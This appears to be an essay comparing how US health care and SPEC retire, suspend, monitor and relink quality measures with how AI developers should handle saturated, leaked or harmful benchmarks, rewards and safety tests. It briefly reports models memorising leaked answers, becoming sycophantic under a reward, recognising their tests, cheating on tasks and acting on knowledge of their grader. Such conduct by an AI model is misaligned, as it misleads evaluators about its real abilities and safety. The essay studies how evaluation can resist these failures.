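Ties do less damage in training. If the algorithm compares each answer's score with the average and all four answers to a task score 1, no answer becomes more likely, so the model learns nothing from the task and the computing is wasted. A leaked task is worse, because the model can earn the reward by recalling the fix instead of working it out.

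For safety decisions, only the first cell has a direct precedent, which is Anthropic's handling of its saturated research tests for Claude Opus 4.6. The other four extend CMS's rule on patient harm to AI. For example, a developer that lowers the attack success rate might make a model refuse to tell a nurse what dose of a drug is dangerous. The model would then be less safe to rely on in a hospital, despite its excellent score.

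Immediate action has to cover results the developer has already published. Similarly, the CMS rule for fiscal 2026 removed four hospital measures, including staff vaccination against COVID-19, starting with the 2024 reporting period, which had ended before CMS issued the rule (Quality Reporting Center, *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program*, 2026).

### How much doubt justifies withdrawal

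The table assumes that evaluators know what is wrong, but often they only suspect it. Let q be the chance that a measure is invalid for its use. Let H be the damage from relying on it until the next review if it is invalid, and V its value over the same period if it is valid. Keeping the measure has an expected cost of qH and an expected benefit of (1 − q)V, so evaluators should withdraw it when

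qH > (1 − q)V, which is the same as q > V / (H + V).

With H = 10 and V = 2, the threshold is 2/12, or one in six. Evaluators who think there is a 20% chance that the measure is invalid should withdraw it, even though it is probably valid.

The uses differ mainly in H. These values are invented, but the order is realistic:

| Use | H | V | Withdraw if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1 | 2 | 67% |
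| Training | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| Safety decision | 100 | 2 | 2% |

The same warning can therefore justify different decisions. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a test has leaked, and then a model scores much worse on new questions than on the published ones. If they expect such a gap in 60% of leaked tests and 10% of tests that haven't leaked, the chance of a leak rises to 40% (0.06 / 0.15). That is enough reason to stop training on the test or citing it as evidence of safety, but not to take it off a leaderboard.

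V should count only the value the measure adds over the next best option. If a sound replacement would provide 1.5 of the 2 units of value, V is 0.5 and the training threshold falls from 17% to about 5%. Developers who build a successor early can therefore act on weaker suspicions.

A threshold of 2% looks unworkable for safety, since few evaluators could be 98% sure of any test. But H depends on how much the decision relies on that one test. If a developer also has strong evidence that its safeguards work, an invalid result does less damage and the threshold rises. A more serious objection is that a developer might withdraw the test and release the model anyway on weaker evidence, such as a small staff survey, which would make people less safe. The comparison works for safety only if withdrawing the test also means withdrawing the claim it supported, so that the developer has to find other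 evidence or wait.

Evaluators can usually do better by auditing a measure before deciding whether to keep or retire it. If H = 10, V = 2 and q = 25%, keeping the measure for the whole period is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 10 = −1, and retiring it is worth 0. If an audit lasting a tenth of the period would settle whether the measure is valid, evaluators could suspend the measure during the audit and have a 75% chance of restoring it for the remaining nine tenths. That is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.35, so suspension is the best choice as long as the audit costs less than 1.35.

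If q were 10%, below the threshold, evaluators should still consider an audit but keep using the measure in the meantime. The threshold is for deciding whether to use a measure while investigating it. If the measure is used for training, they should suspend it at a somewhat lower q than the formula gives, because a model can learn a bad behavior during a short audit and keep it afterwards.

CMS uses suspension in this way in its programme for rural emergency hospitals. According to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, CMS suspends a measure that raises safety concerns, then proposes any permanent action in its next suitable rulemaking. This removes the incentive for hospitals immediately, and CMS doesn't have to decide the measure's future on early evidence.

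A suspension needs an end date. Without one, a developer could suspend an embarrassing test indefinitely and never admit to retiring it.

### Monitoring a measure after retirement

When evaluators retire a measure because everyone scores well on it, they could still run it occasionally without rewarding or publicising the results, because performance may slip after the measure is retired, as it did on many indicators in British general practice.

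The National Quality Forum's *Inactive Endorsement with Reserve Status* (2014) set up a category for this purpose. A topped-out measure could be kept for periodic checks, but only if strong, direct evidence linked it to patients' health and its high scores reflected better care and not, for instance, better paperwork. The forum noted at the time that there was rarely evidence that performance would deteriorate without monitoring, though most of the British studies came later.

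The Partnership for Quality Measurement's *Endorsement & Maintenance* page lists the category as no longer in use. Under the current process, a measure loses endorsement when no meaningful gap in care remains or when scores have stopped changing. This saves reviewers' time, but it discards both the measures most likely to have produced a lasting habit and those whose scores depend on the incentive, and reviewers can't distinguish the two by their high scores.

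AI developers already use something close to reserve status. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises teams to let ability tests with high pass rates "graduate" into a regression suite, a set of tasks they run continuously to check that an agent can still do what it used to. The agent should pass nearly all of them, so any drop in its pass rate is a warning that it may have got worse.

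Such checks can be small. Suppose models score 97% on a retired benchmark of 500 questions, and evaluators give each new model a random 100 of them and investigate if it makes eight or more mistakes. A model still at 97% would set off a false alarm about 1% of the time. The check would catch a model that had slipped to 90% about 79% of the time, but one that had slipped to 95% only about 13% of the time.

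England's experience is less encouraging. After dropping indicators from QOF, its payment scheme for general practices, it kept collecting data on some of them because, according to NHS Digital's *Indicators no longer in QOF (INLIQ) business rules*, the health department and other bodies considered the information essential. But GP Contract's *Retired QOF Indicators* (2016) reports that, for technical and other reasons, just over half of practices had data in the first set of results.

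The practices that supplied data may also have differed from the rest. NHS Health Check, a national programme of check-ups, found that practices reporting in 2018/19 had scored slightly higher the year before than those that did not report. Part of an apparent improvement could therefore have come from weaker practices dropping out. NHS Digital, which published the data, later found in its *Indicators no longer in QOF INLIQ review* that people used the data very little compared with other data on general practice contracts.

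Doctors also suspected that unpaid monitoring would become an obligation. Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, reported that NHS England apologised after the agency collecting the data wrongly told practices they had to keep providing the services. A corrected statement said the data were "not intended for performance management".

AI evaluators can avoid some of these problems because they can run the test themselves, without needing thousands of practices to volunteer data. But a company could keep advertising its score on a retired benchmark, or train on the questions to avoid an embarrassing fall, so the evaluators should keep the sample private and leave the results out of rankings and rewards. A falling score can also be misleading. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a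 better result than the expected answer. Evaluators therefore have to read the failures before concluding that the model has got worse.

On balance, a saturated benchmark is worth monitoring if its high scores reflect real skill, especially if losing that skill would hurt users. A leaked benchmark is hardly worth monitoring, because a model can score 97% from memory after it has lost the skill. For a harmful measure, evaluators should monitor the harm instead of the old score. After withdrawing the pneumonia rule, for example, a hospital would learn more by counting patients given unnecessary antibiotics than by counting those given antibiotics within four hours. After a reward has made a model sycophantic, the developer should test for flattery instead of tracking thumbs-up ratings.

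### Where hospitals are a poor guide

Replacing a measure is usually much easier in AI than in health care. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that developers can run a new benchmark on existing models immediately, since no model has to be trained for it. A hospital cannot treat last year's patients again under a new definition. AI evaluators therefore lose less by withdrawing a doubtful benchmark, and should do so sooner than CMS would. This advantage shrinks if the test is expensive or older models are no longer available. It doesn't extend to rewards, because replacing a reward means repeating some of the training.

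AI developers can also test a suspect reward signal by training two copies of a model, one with the signal and one without, and comparing the results. Health care payers could run a similar experiment by withdrawing incentives from randomly chosen hospitals, but it would take years and they seldom try.

The review schedule for clinical measures is too slow for AI. CMS describes a schedule in which endorsed measures are reviewed every five years, with one status report after three years. According to Anthropic, language models' scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year. The release of a new model is a better trigger for a review than a fixed date.

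A fixed model also doesn't lose a skill because evaluators stop testing it, whereas doctors can gradually stop checking patients' feet after the payments end. The risk of relapse comes with a new model, an update, or a change to the model's instructions or tools. Evaluators therefore need to run a retired benchmark only when one of these changes occurs, so monitoring takes less work than it did in England.

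Clinical measures mostly don't need to be kept secret. CMS can publish the exact blood-pressure target because a doctor who knows it still has to lower the patient's pressure or falsify the record. A model that has seen a test's answers, however, may pass without the skill being tested. Evaluators who want to keep a test usable therefore have to hide at least some of its questions, which makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in them.

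For safety, the most important difference between medicine and AI is what evaluators can observe. Medical researchers can count deaths, as they did in the ACCORD trial, although the dispute over readmission penalties shows that even deaths can be hard to interpret. Some AI outcomes can also be observed, such as whether a software patch works in daily use. But developers can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a model would help cause one. If evaluators needed proof of harm before withdrawing a measure, withdrawal would come too late for the worst risks. They have to act on indirect evidence, such as a model that recognises its tests or a monitor that misses planted misbehaviour, and accept that they will sometimes suspend a sound measure.

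## How can a measure be changed without losing comparability with past scores?

After a measure is repaired, its new scores usually can't be compared directly with its old ones. If a model scored 60% on a benchmark in 2025 and its successor scores 70% on a corrected version in 2026, the ten extra points could come from a better model or an easier test. Evaluators can often separate the two effects, but doing so is much easier if they prepare while the old version still works.

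### Minor and material changes

CMS defines a material change to a quality measure as one that alters the measure's concept, meaning or strength. Its examples of changes that can materially affect results include a different patient group, a different way of measuring, a new data source and an extension to new care settings. A developer who makes a material change during a comprehensive reevaluation has to test the revised measure and should invite public comment. Minor changes usually need no public comment.

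AI evaluators can apply a more direct test by scoring the same saved answers under both sets of rules. A change that moves a model's score from 71.2% to 71.4% is minor, while one that moves it to 80% is material, even if the evaluators edited only a few words. A change can also be material for one use and minor for another. The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam, for example, were material for the scores but not for the ranking.

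Medicare's payment programmes mostly start a new baseline after a material change rather than convert old scores. The Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program scores hospitals on their performance or their improvement since an earlier period, whichever gives more points. Improvement can't be measured if the measure's definition changed in between. When CMS revised its survey of hospital patients in January 2025, it decided to base payments for fiscal 2027 to 2029 only on the six parts of the survey that had stayed the same. The revised survey counts from fiscal 2030, after hospitals have built up results on it.

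MIPS, Medicare's payment programme for clinicians, normally sets its scoring scale from results two years earlier. If a changed measure has no comparable earlier results, CMS uses the current year's, so clinicians don't know during the year what results will earn a given score. This is slow and inconvenient, but it keeps a change in the measure, such as a new questionnaire, from being mistaken for a change in care.

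### Version numbers, parallel runs and links

The simplest precaution is to label every version. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend showing the version number next to the benchmark's name wherever anyone cites it, and giving each version a Digital Object Identifier (DOI), a permanent code. If a developer doesn't state a version, readers should assume that any test run before the date of a change used the previous one. They can't make a similar assumption about later tests, because both versions may still be in use.

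A version number should also cover the grading program, the instructions and the software that runs the model, since any of these can affect the score. But different version numbers only show that two scores may not be comparable. Evaluators have to run both versions on the same models to find out how much a revision changed the scores.

With enough models in common, they can go further and estimate what an older model would have scored on the new test. Suppose five invented models take both tests:

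| Model | Old test | New test | New score predicted from old | Old test, if it were saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 17 | 14 | 97 |
| Q | 50 | 19 | 22 | 96 |
| R | 60 | 28 | 30 | 98 |
| S | 70 | 41 | 38 | 96 |
| T | 80 | 45 | 46 | 98 |

The old scores average 60 and the new ones 30, and the new scores are 0.8 times as spread out. Matching the averages and the spreads gives the link:

new = 30 + 0.8 × (old − 60)

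The link's predictions are within three points for all five models. A model that is no longer available and scored 65 on the old test would have scored about 34 on the new one. The link is unreliable outside the range of the five models' scores. For example, it converts an old score of 20 into −2.

The last column shows why evaluators shouldn't wait until the old test is saturated. The saturated scores average 97 and differ by at most two points, so matching the spreads turns each old point into 12.6 new ones. A past score of 96% converts to 17, and 97% converts to 30. On a 500-question test, that one-point difference is five answers, which luck could easily produce. Fitting a regression line, another common method, gives 3.25 new points for each old one. With the unsaturated scores, the two methods nearly agree, at 0.8 and 0.78.

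Evaluators should link the old and new versions of a measure while several models still have middling scores on both. They may need to include older, weaker models, which requires keeping access to them.

A link also assumes that both tests measure the same ability. Scores on a test of retrieving single facts could be converted to the scale of a test of reasoning over many facts, but the converted scores would describe an ability the older model was never tested on. If leaked answers inflated the old scores, the converted scores will be inflated too.

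### How METR revised its time horizons

METR has revised its best-known measure, the *time horizon*, several times since March 2025. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

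METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If a task takes a person time t, the estimated chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the agent would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

In January 2026, METR changed both the tasks and the software that runs them. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. By subtraction, 102 tasks stayed the same. METR removed or altered tasks mainly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or agents could easily cheat on them. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the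 rest.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some of the oldest would have needed major software changes. The table shows six of the results.

| Model | Original horizon (minutes) | Revised horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
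| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The original range for Opus 4.5 was 110 to 1,268 minutes, and adding more long tasks narrowed it to 170 to 729. But estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the estimated trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised estimated yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the improvement worth a slight change in what it is estimating.

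Side-by-side runs helped METR work out how much of the change came from the tasks. Its results for o3 cover all four combinations:

| o3's time horizon (minutes) | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised the estimate with either version of the software. The new software lowered it on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones. If METR had run only the first and last combinations, it would have seen a rise of 25 minutes and could not have said what caused it.

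METR could not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their original estimates with the revised ones for later models. The combined trend since 2019 has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the original trend. This match is weaker evidence of comparability because both trends use the same estimates for the three oldest models. If the new tasks would have lowered those models' horizons, as they lowered GPT-4's, a fully revised trend would be steeper.

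METR made another correction in March, this time only to the calculation. Its formula had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow (METR, 2026). Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR had kept the results, so it could recalculate the horizons without having agents repeat any tasks. Judged by rescoring saved answers, the change was material for the newest models.

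The newest models were most affected because few tasks were long enough to challenge them, so their estimates depended largely on the shape of the curve. For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but the estimate fell to nine hours when METR replaced the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. Occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve and pushing its halfway point towards longer tasks. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

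### Why the trend is more reliable than the level

Some errors in METR's time horizons cancel out when evaluators compare models. If METR had overstated every task's length by a factor of two, reported horizons of one, two and four hours would really be 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. The doubling time would still be right because every horizon would be off by the same factor.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty about human completion times affects the results. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's January revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, so changing the tasks can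 affect the trend more than correcting the human times.

Equal growth in the time horizon also doesn't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

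Adding very long tasks may change what the measure means. METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. Adding collaborative projects would make the measure more realistic, but it would be a material change in CMS's sense, because a longer horizon would then partly reflect skill at working with others.

In November 2026, METR extended the task set again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the original ones and some that no program can grade. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments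 and did worse than people.

The evaluation designs show how hard it is to track progress on such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That suggests improvement, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. The researchers' standards may also change from year to year. They could check by regrading some of last year's designs, mixed in unlabelled with the new ones, to see whether the grades change.

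### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

METR links versions of a single measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, places results from dozens of different benchmarks on a single scale. It uses a form of item response theory that treats each benchmark as if it were one question with partial credit:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

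Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, an easy one (difficulty 0) and a hard one (difficulty 3). An old model scores 73% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is about 1. A new model has a score only on the hard benchmark, 50%, so its capability is 3. The models share no benchmark, but the formula predicts that the new one would score 95% on the easy benchmark and the old one 12% on the hard one. Other models must have scores on both benchmarks, or on a chain of overlapping ones, because otherwise nobody could tell how much harder the hard benchmark is than the easy one.

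The scale is arbitrary, since adding 100 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. New results can change the estimates for models already on the scale, so anyone quoting an index value should give its date.

The method makes some strong assumptions:

- One underlying ability explains the scores. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at everything else doesn't fit.
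- A benchmark's difficulty stays the same. If its answers leak, later models will look more capable than they are.
- Scores can range from 0% to 100%. Lucky guesses raise the floor of a multiple-choice test, and wrong answer keys lower the ceiling.

Saturation causes much the same problem here as in the linking example. On the fitted curve, a gain from 97% to 98% represents about ten times as much capability as a gain from 50% to 51%. The index works best when some benchmarks are still hard for the latest models.

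A consistent scale also doesn't show that the index measures what users need. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Epoch AI separately compared several measures of progress and found acceleration in three, but noted that those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

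### Composite indexes and what readers can infer

Many composite indexes average the scores on their component tests. When the publisher replaces a saturated test with a harder one, every model's score can fall. Version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, introduced in January 2026, lowered the top score from about 73 to about 50, although no model had become worse. Epoch AI's index would avoid most of such a fall because it accounts for the new benchmark's estimated difficulty.

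Replacing a component can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an index averages four tests. Model A scores 96, 60, 50 and 40, and model B scores 94, 64, 46 and 36. A leads by 61.5 to 60. The publisher then replaces the first test with a harder one, on which A scores 20 and B scores 40. B now leads by 46.5 to 42.5. The new ranking may be more useful, but it doesn't show that B has improved relative to A, since neither model has changed.

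Without any link between the old and new versions, readers can still ask whether the revision could account for the whole difference between two scores. For example, the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection of difficult mathematics problems, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

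Removing or correcting a quarter of the problems could change a model's score by at most 25 points, so the revision can't explain a rise of more than 90 points unless it altered nearly the whole tier. The tier originally had 50 problems, and 97.6% is the score for missing one problem out of 41 or 42, so the revision probably removed eight or nine. The rise is real, although its exact size is uncertain. If the score had risen from 80% to 90%, a revision of that size could have produced the entire gain.

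| What the evaluators publish | What readers can infer across versions |
|---|---|
| Old and new scores for the same models | How far the revision moved scores, and how those models compare on the new version |
| Old scores converted through a link | Roughly where an old model would stand, within the range of the linking models |
| One fitted scale for many benchmarks | Differences in a general ability, if the assumptions hold and all the values come from the same date |
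| Only the new scores, with the share of tasks changed | Progress larger than the revision could have caused |
| Only the new scores | How models compare on the new version, with no estimate of progress |

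## Who should decide, and what keeps the decision honest?

The people who built a measure, or whose work it scores, usually know the most about its faults, but they often benefit from keeping it. US health care addresses this conflict of interest by dividing the decision among several bodies. An AI laboratory can design a test, run it on its own model, and decide alone when to drop it.

### How US health care divides the decision

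A measure's steward is responsible for its definition, and the developer usually consults a panel of experts during a full review. CMS calls it best practice to reuse the panel that helped build the measure. Those experts know the reasons for its design, but they also have to judge their own work.

An outside organisation provides the more independent check. A 2008 law requires the government to hire one, and CMS says Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, now holds the contract. According to CMS, Battelle endorses a measure only if at least 75% of a committee votes for it, so if 20 members vote, six sceptics can block an endorsement. But CMS may use measures that have not been endorsed, so a refusal puts pressure on the agency without binding it.

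Anyone may ask the endorsing body for an early review on the grounds, for example, that the scores misjudge quality or that the measure encourages harmful care. The *Early Maintenance Review Policy* of the National Quality Forum, Battelle's predecessor, called for "adequate, high-quality, and consistent evidence". That standard discourages frivolous requests, but early warnings seldom meet it. Metersky's warning about the pneumonia rule, for example, rested on 86 patient records.

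CMS then decides what happens in its own programmes, normally after taking public comments.

### What the division buys, and what it costs

Public comment creates a record of who warned an agency and how it answered. When CMS circulated a draft rule on SEP-1, the disputed sepsis measure, commenters said it would burden hospitals and might encourage overuse of antibiotics. CMS replied that it "respectfully" disagreed that the burden outweighed the benefits (Becker's Hospital Review, *Dr. Pronovost’s wish for SEP-1 and other quality measurements*). The comments did not change the decision, but if SEP-1 proves harmful, there will be a record that CMS was warned.

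The division also lets outsiders challenge a decision. Any party could appeal a National Quality Forum endorsement to a five-member board (National Quality Forum, 2022). The appeal over the sepsis measure SEP-1 was the first in seven years, according to the Forum. In their *Appeal Request* (2022), six medical societies complained that the measure's stewards and CMS had repeatedly interrupted the committee's discussion, while two panellists with expertise on SEP-1 had to sit out. They added that the committee had not reviewed new sepsis guidelines, which rated the evidence for several parts of SEP-1 lower than before.

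The appeal took almost four months and failed without a debate on whether SEP-1 saves lives. It also shows how hard it is to keep interested parties out of the decision. ACDIS's *National Quality Forum rejects appeal on sepsis measure* reports that three members were excluded for a supposed conflict of interest that amounted to having expertise and publications on sepsis. The societies had interests of their own, since SEP-1 grades many of their members' work. On the other side, Sepsis Alliance, a patient organisation, welcomed the ruling the same day in *A Decision on SEP-1* (2022) and credited the measure with saving lives. I think the best rule is to let stewards and published critics give evidence and answer questions, but not vote.

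Adding measures has also been easier than removing them. From 2011, CMS asked a panel of hospitals, insurers, patients' representatives and others which measures to adopt. Congress authorised advice on removals only in December 2020. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Applications Partnership 2021-2022 Considerations for Measure Set Removal in Federal Programs* (2021) describes the first trial of such advice, in which the panel considered 22 measures in two days.

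Committee members voted 18 to 1 to remove a measure of smoking treatment in psychiatric hospitals. They voted 20 to 1 to keep one on patients' body temperature after surgery, although it had lost its endorsement and clinicians in another programme averaged 98% on it. Surgery centres averaged only 86%, which was a good reason to keep it. Members also said they had too few measures for such centres, and one co-chair said the committee felt compelled to keep flawed measures when it had nothing better. Keeping a flawed measure for that reason makes sense if it still provides some information, but not if it does harm.

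The trial also showed the burden on reviewers, who said they needed more data before such decisions. For example, CMS told them that an internal audit of the penalties for heart failure readmissions had not substantiated concerns about unintended consequences. Members voted 15 to 4 to keep the measure. The audit was weaker reassurance than an independent one would have been, because CMS runs the penalties.

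Smaller organisations can do this with fewer resources. MPOG, a research and quality network in anaesthesia, assigns each reviewer at most two measures. The reviewer fills in a template, recommends continuing, modifying or retiring each measure, and presents the case to a committee, according to MPOG's *Measure Review Process*. Volunteers who maintain an AI benchmark could do the same.

### Who gains from a bad AI measure

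A lab that leads on a flawed benchmark has little reason to expose the flaw. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that changing benchmarks breaks the continuity of leaderboards and undermines claims the lab has already made. Meta tuned Llama 4 for benchmarks under the same commercial pressure.

OpenAI's reversals on SWE-bench are evidence against the most cynical view, because it abandoned a benchmark it had helped create and published evidence that its own model had memorised answers. But OpenAI chose which benchmark to audit, and that choice can mislead even if every audit is honest. Suppose two equally good models each lead on ten of 20 benchmarks, and four of each ten have serious flaws. One laboratory audits only the ten on which its model trails, finds the four flawed ones and persuades everyone to drop them. Its model now leads by ten benchmarks to six, although every retirement was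 justified. An honest process needs someone other than the laboratory to choose what to audit, or a rule that covers every benchmark.

San Joaquin and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that benchmark authors may resist retirement to protect their reputations and the software tied to their work. Some benchmarks also stay in use because they are famous. ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, became a standard partly because of its association with AlexNet, an influential early image-recognition model. Other authors leave or run out of money, and then nobody remains to announce that the benchmark has failed.

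Regulators want stable rules, but tests can become outdated within months. In their slides on saturation, Akhtar and Reuel warn that officials often cannot update fixed lists of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks go stale. They consider saturation worst on a benchmark with known validity problems, because it creates false confidence that a question about a model's abilities is settled. A regulator can reduce the delay in updating tests by putting the requirement in the rule and naming acceptable tests in a separate list that officials can change quickly. CMS is moving in that direction by using a website instead of the Federal Register to publish its 2027 list of clinician measures with fixed scoring.

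### How SPEC retires a benchmark

For years, the computer industry has had written rules for retiring benchmarks. Hewlett-Packard, Sun and two other computer makers founded the non-profit Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) in 1988 to develop fair speed tests. SPEC's members, who include companies whose products it measures, elect the steering committee that approves each retirement.

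SPEC (2024) sets out the procedure:

- More than two thirds of the committee members voting yes or no must approve the retirement.
- SPEC posts a public notice giving the date after which it will accept no more results. It recommends six months' notice and allows three to twelve.
- If a new benchmark replaces the old one, SPEC may require anyone submitting an old-style result during a transition period to submit a new one with it.

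SPEC's voting rule puts the burden of proof on members who want to retire a benchmark. If 12 members vote, four can block the retirement, whereas at Battelle a minority can deny a measure its endorsement. SPEC's rule suits a speed test, because companies plan products and purchases around the test and an outdated one does limited harm. A safety metric should follow Battelle's rule, because serious doubts among a minority are a good reason to stop relying on it.

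SPEC followed this procedure with its best-known suite, which tests processors. By April 2026 it had published more than 51,000 results for the 2017 version (SPEC). Despite this heavy use, SPEC released a successor on May 5, after evaluating more than 70 candidate applications (SPEC (2026)), and scheduled the old version's retirement for November, six months later (SPEC). SPEC's incentives may help, because it charges for licences and can sell a new suite. An academic benchmark, by contrast, brings its authors citations for as long as people keep using it.

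Old results remain available, and SPEC still lets people publish results for the retired 2006 version if they plainly disclose that the benchmark has been retired. SPEC provides no official factor for converting scores between the 2017 and 2026 versions, according to ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite*. The optional transition period could help link the two versions because it produces old and new scores for the same machines.

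SPEC also has a way to deal with gaming. An Intel compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, contained an optimisation that relied on advance knowledge of one test's code and data. SPEC stopped publishing results that used it and added a warning to more than 2,600 existing ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. It kept those results in its database for historical reference, according to the note quoted by ServeTheHome. AI leaderboards could treat contaminated scores the same way, because deleting them would remove evidence of the contamination.

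Rival companies have a good reason to catch one another cheating, and under SPEC's rules the main reviewer of a result should not work for a company that supplied relevant technology. But rivals can also share an interest in avoiding embarrassment. When SPEC launches a benchmark, it may let companies see one another's first results privately for 24 hours and then withdraw their own, so buyers see only the results that remain. SPEC's policy describes the concern behind this: "will my company be ridiculed because someone else submits a score of 250?" Universities and other non-profits can join the committees that build benchmarks, but those that choose the cheaper associate membership cannot vote for the steering committee.

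SPEC's timetable is also too slow for AI. SPEC took almost nine years to replace its 2017 suite, while OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it. AI benchmarks need an emergency procedure like the one CMS has for patient harm. The maintainer would post a warning on the day it finds a serious fault and settle the details later.

### Public lists and a role for the EU

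San Joaquin and colleagues want outsiders to be able to deprecate a benchmark when its authors can't or won't. A government agency, industry group or public-interest organisation would keep a public list of deprecated benchmarks, with evidence and reasons for each. In one of their hypothetical cases, a safety institute asks a university group to withdraw a chemistry benchmark. The group has run out of funding and doesn't reply, so after a set period the institute lists it as deprecated.

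Developers could appeal, and the list's owner would at least name a contact person, set a deadline for a decision and consider repairing part of the benchmark instead of dropping all of it. San Joaquin and colleagues also recommend a board of independent experts. The SEP-1 case suggests that this board should have a broader remit than the National Quality Forum's had, so that it can consider whether the original decision was right as well as whether the process was fair. During an appeal, a suspect safety metric should stay suspended, but a benchmark used only for rankings can stay in use with a warning.

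Their most detailed sketch would give this job to the AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI Act. The office would regularly review benchmarks for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons. It could study published scores and criticism, test models itself or consult experts. After listing a benchmark, it would notify national authorities, and companies selling models in the EU would have to update their technical reports by a deadline. The office could accredit other organisations to cover less urgent risks.

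San Joaquin and colleagues proposed this in 2025, when they wrote that no regulation required anyone to reassess whether benchmarks were still valid. They argue that the AI Act already gives the office a basis for such lists, because it provides for supplementing the benchmarks used to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk.

They go too far in suggesting that authorities could speed up retirement by blocking access to models tested on deprecated benchmarks. Developers might respond by publishing fewer results, and an old test can still be useful for detecting lost skills. A better rule would let developers run any test but stop them from citing a deprecated one to support a safety claim.

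### Rewards and tests that outsiders cannot see

Public lists work for public benchmarks, but outsiders can't list a reward model they have never seen. Rival laboratories can't check one another's reward models either, as SPEC's members check results. Users may notice a reward model's effects, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery, but only after the model trained with it is released.

Publishing everything would create new problems, because outsiders could leak test questions and a published rubric might end up in training data. Højmark and colleagues found that a model trained on documents about its grader can act on the information in them.

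There is a good case for leaving some decisions with laboratories, because they have the training records, can keep test items secret and can act fast. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old GPT-4o once it began, whereas a change to a CMS measure can take 17 months. These are strong reasons to let a laboratory stop using a measure on its own, but much weaker reasons to let it decide alone to restore a suspended test, relax a limit or drop a test that its model has failed. Those changes can usually wait for a second opinion, and they are the ones that benefit the laboratory.

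The table shows how that principle might apply. No laboratory or regulator has adopted this division as a whole.

| Measure | Who can stop relying on it at once | Who must agree to restore or loosen it | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
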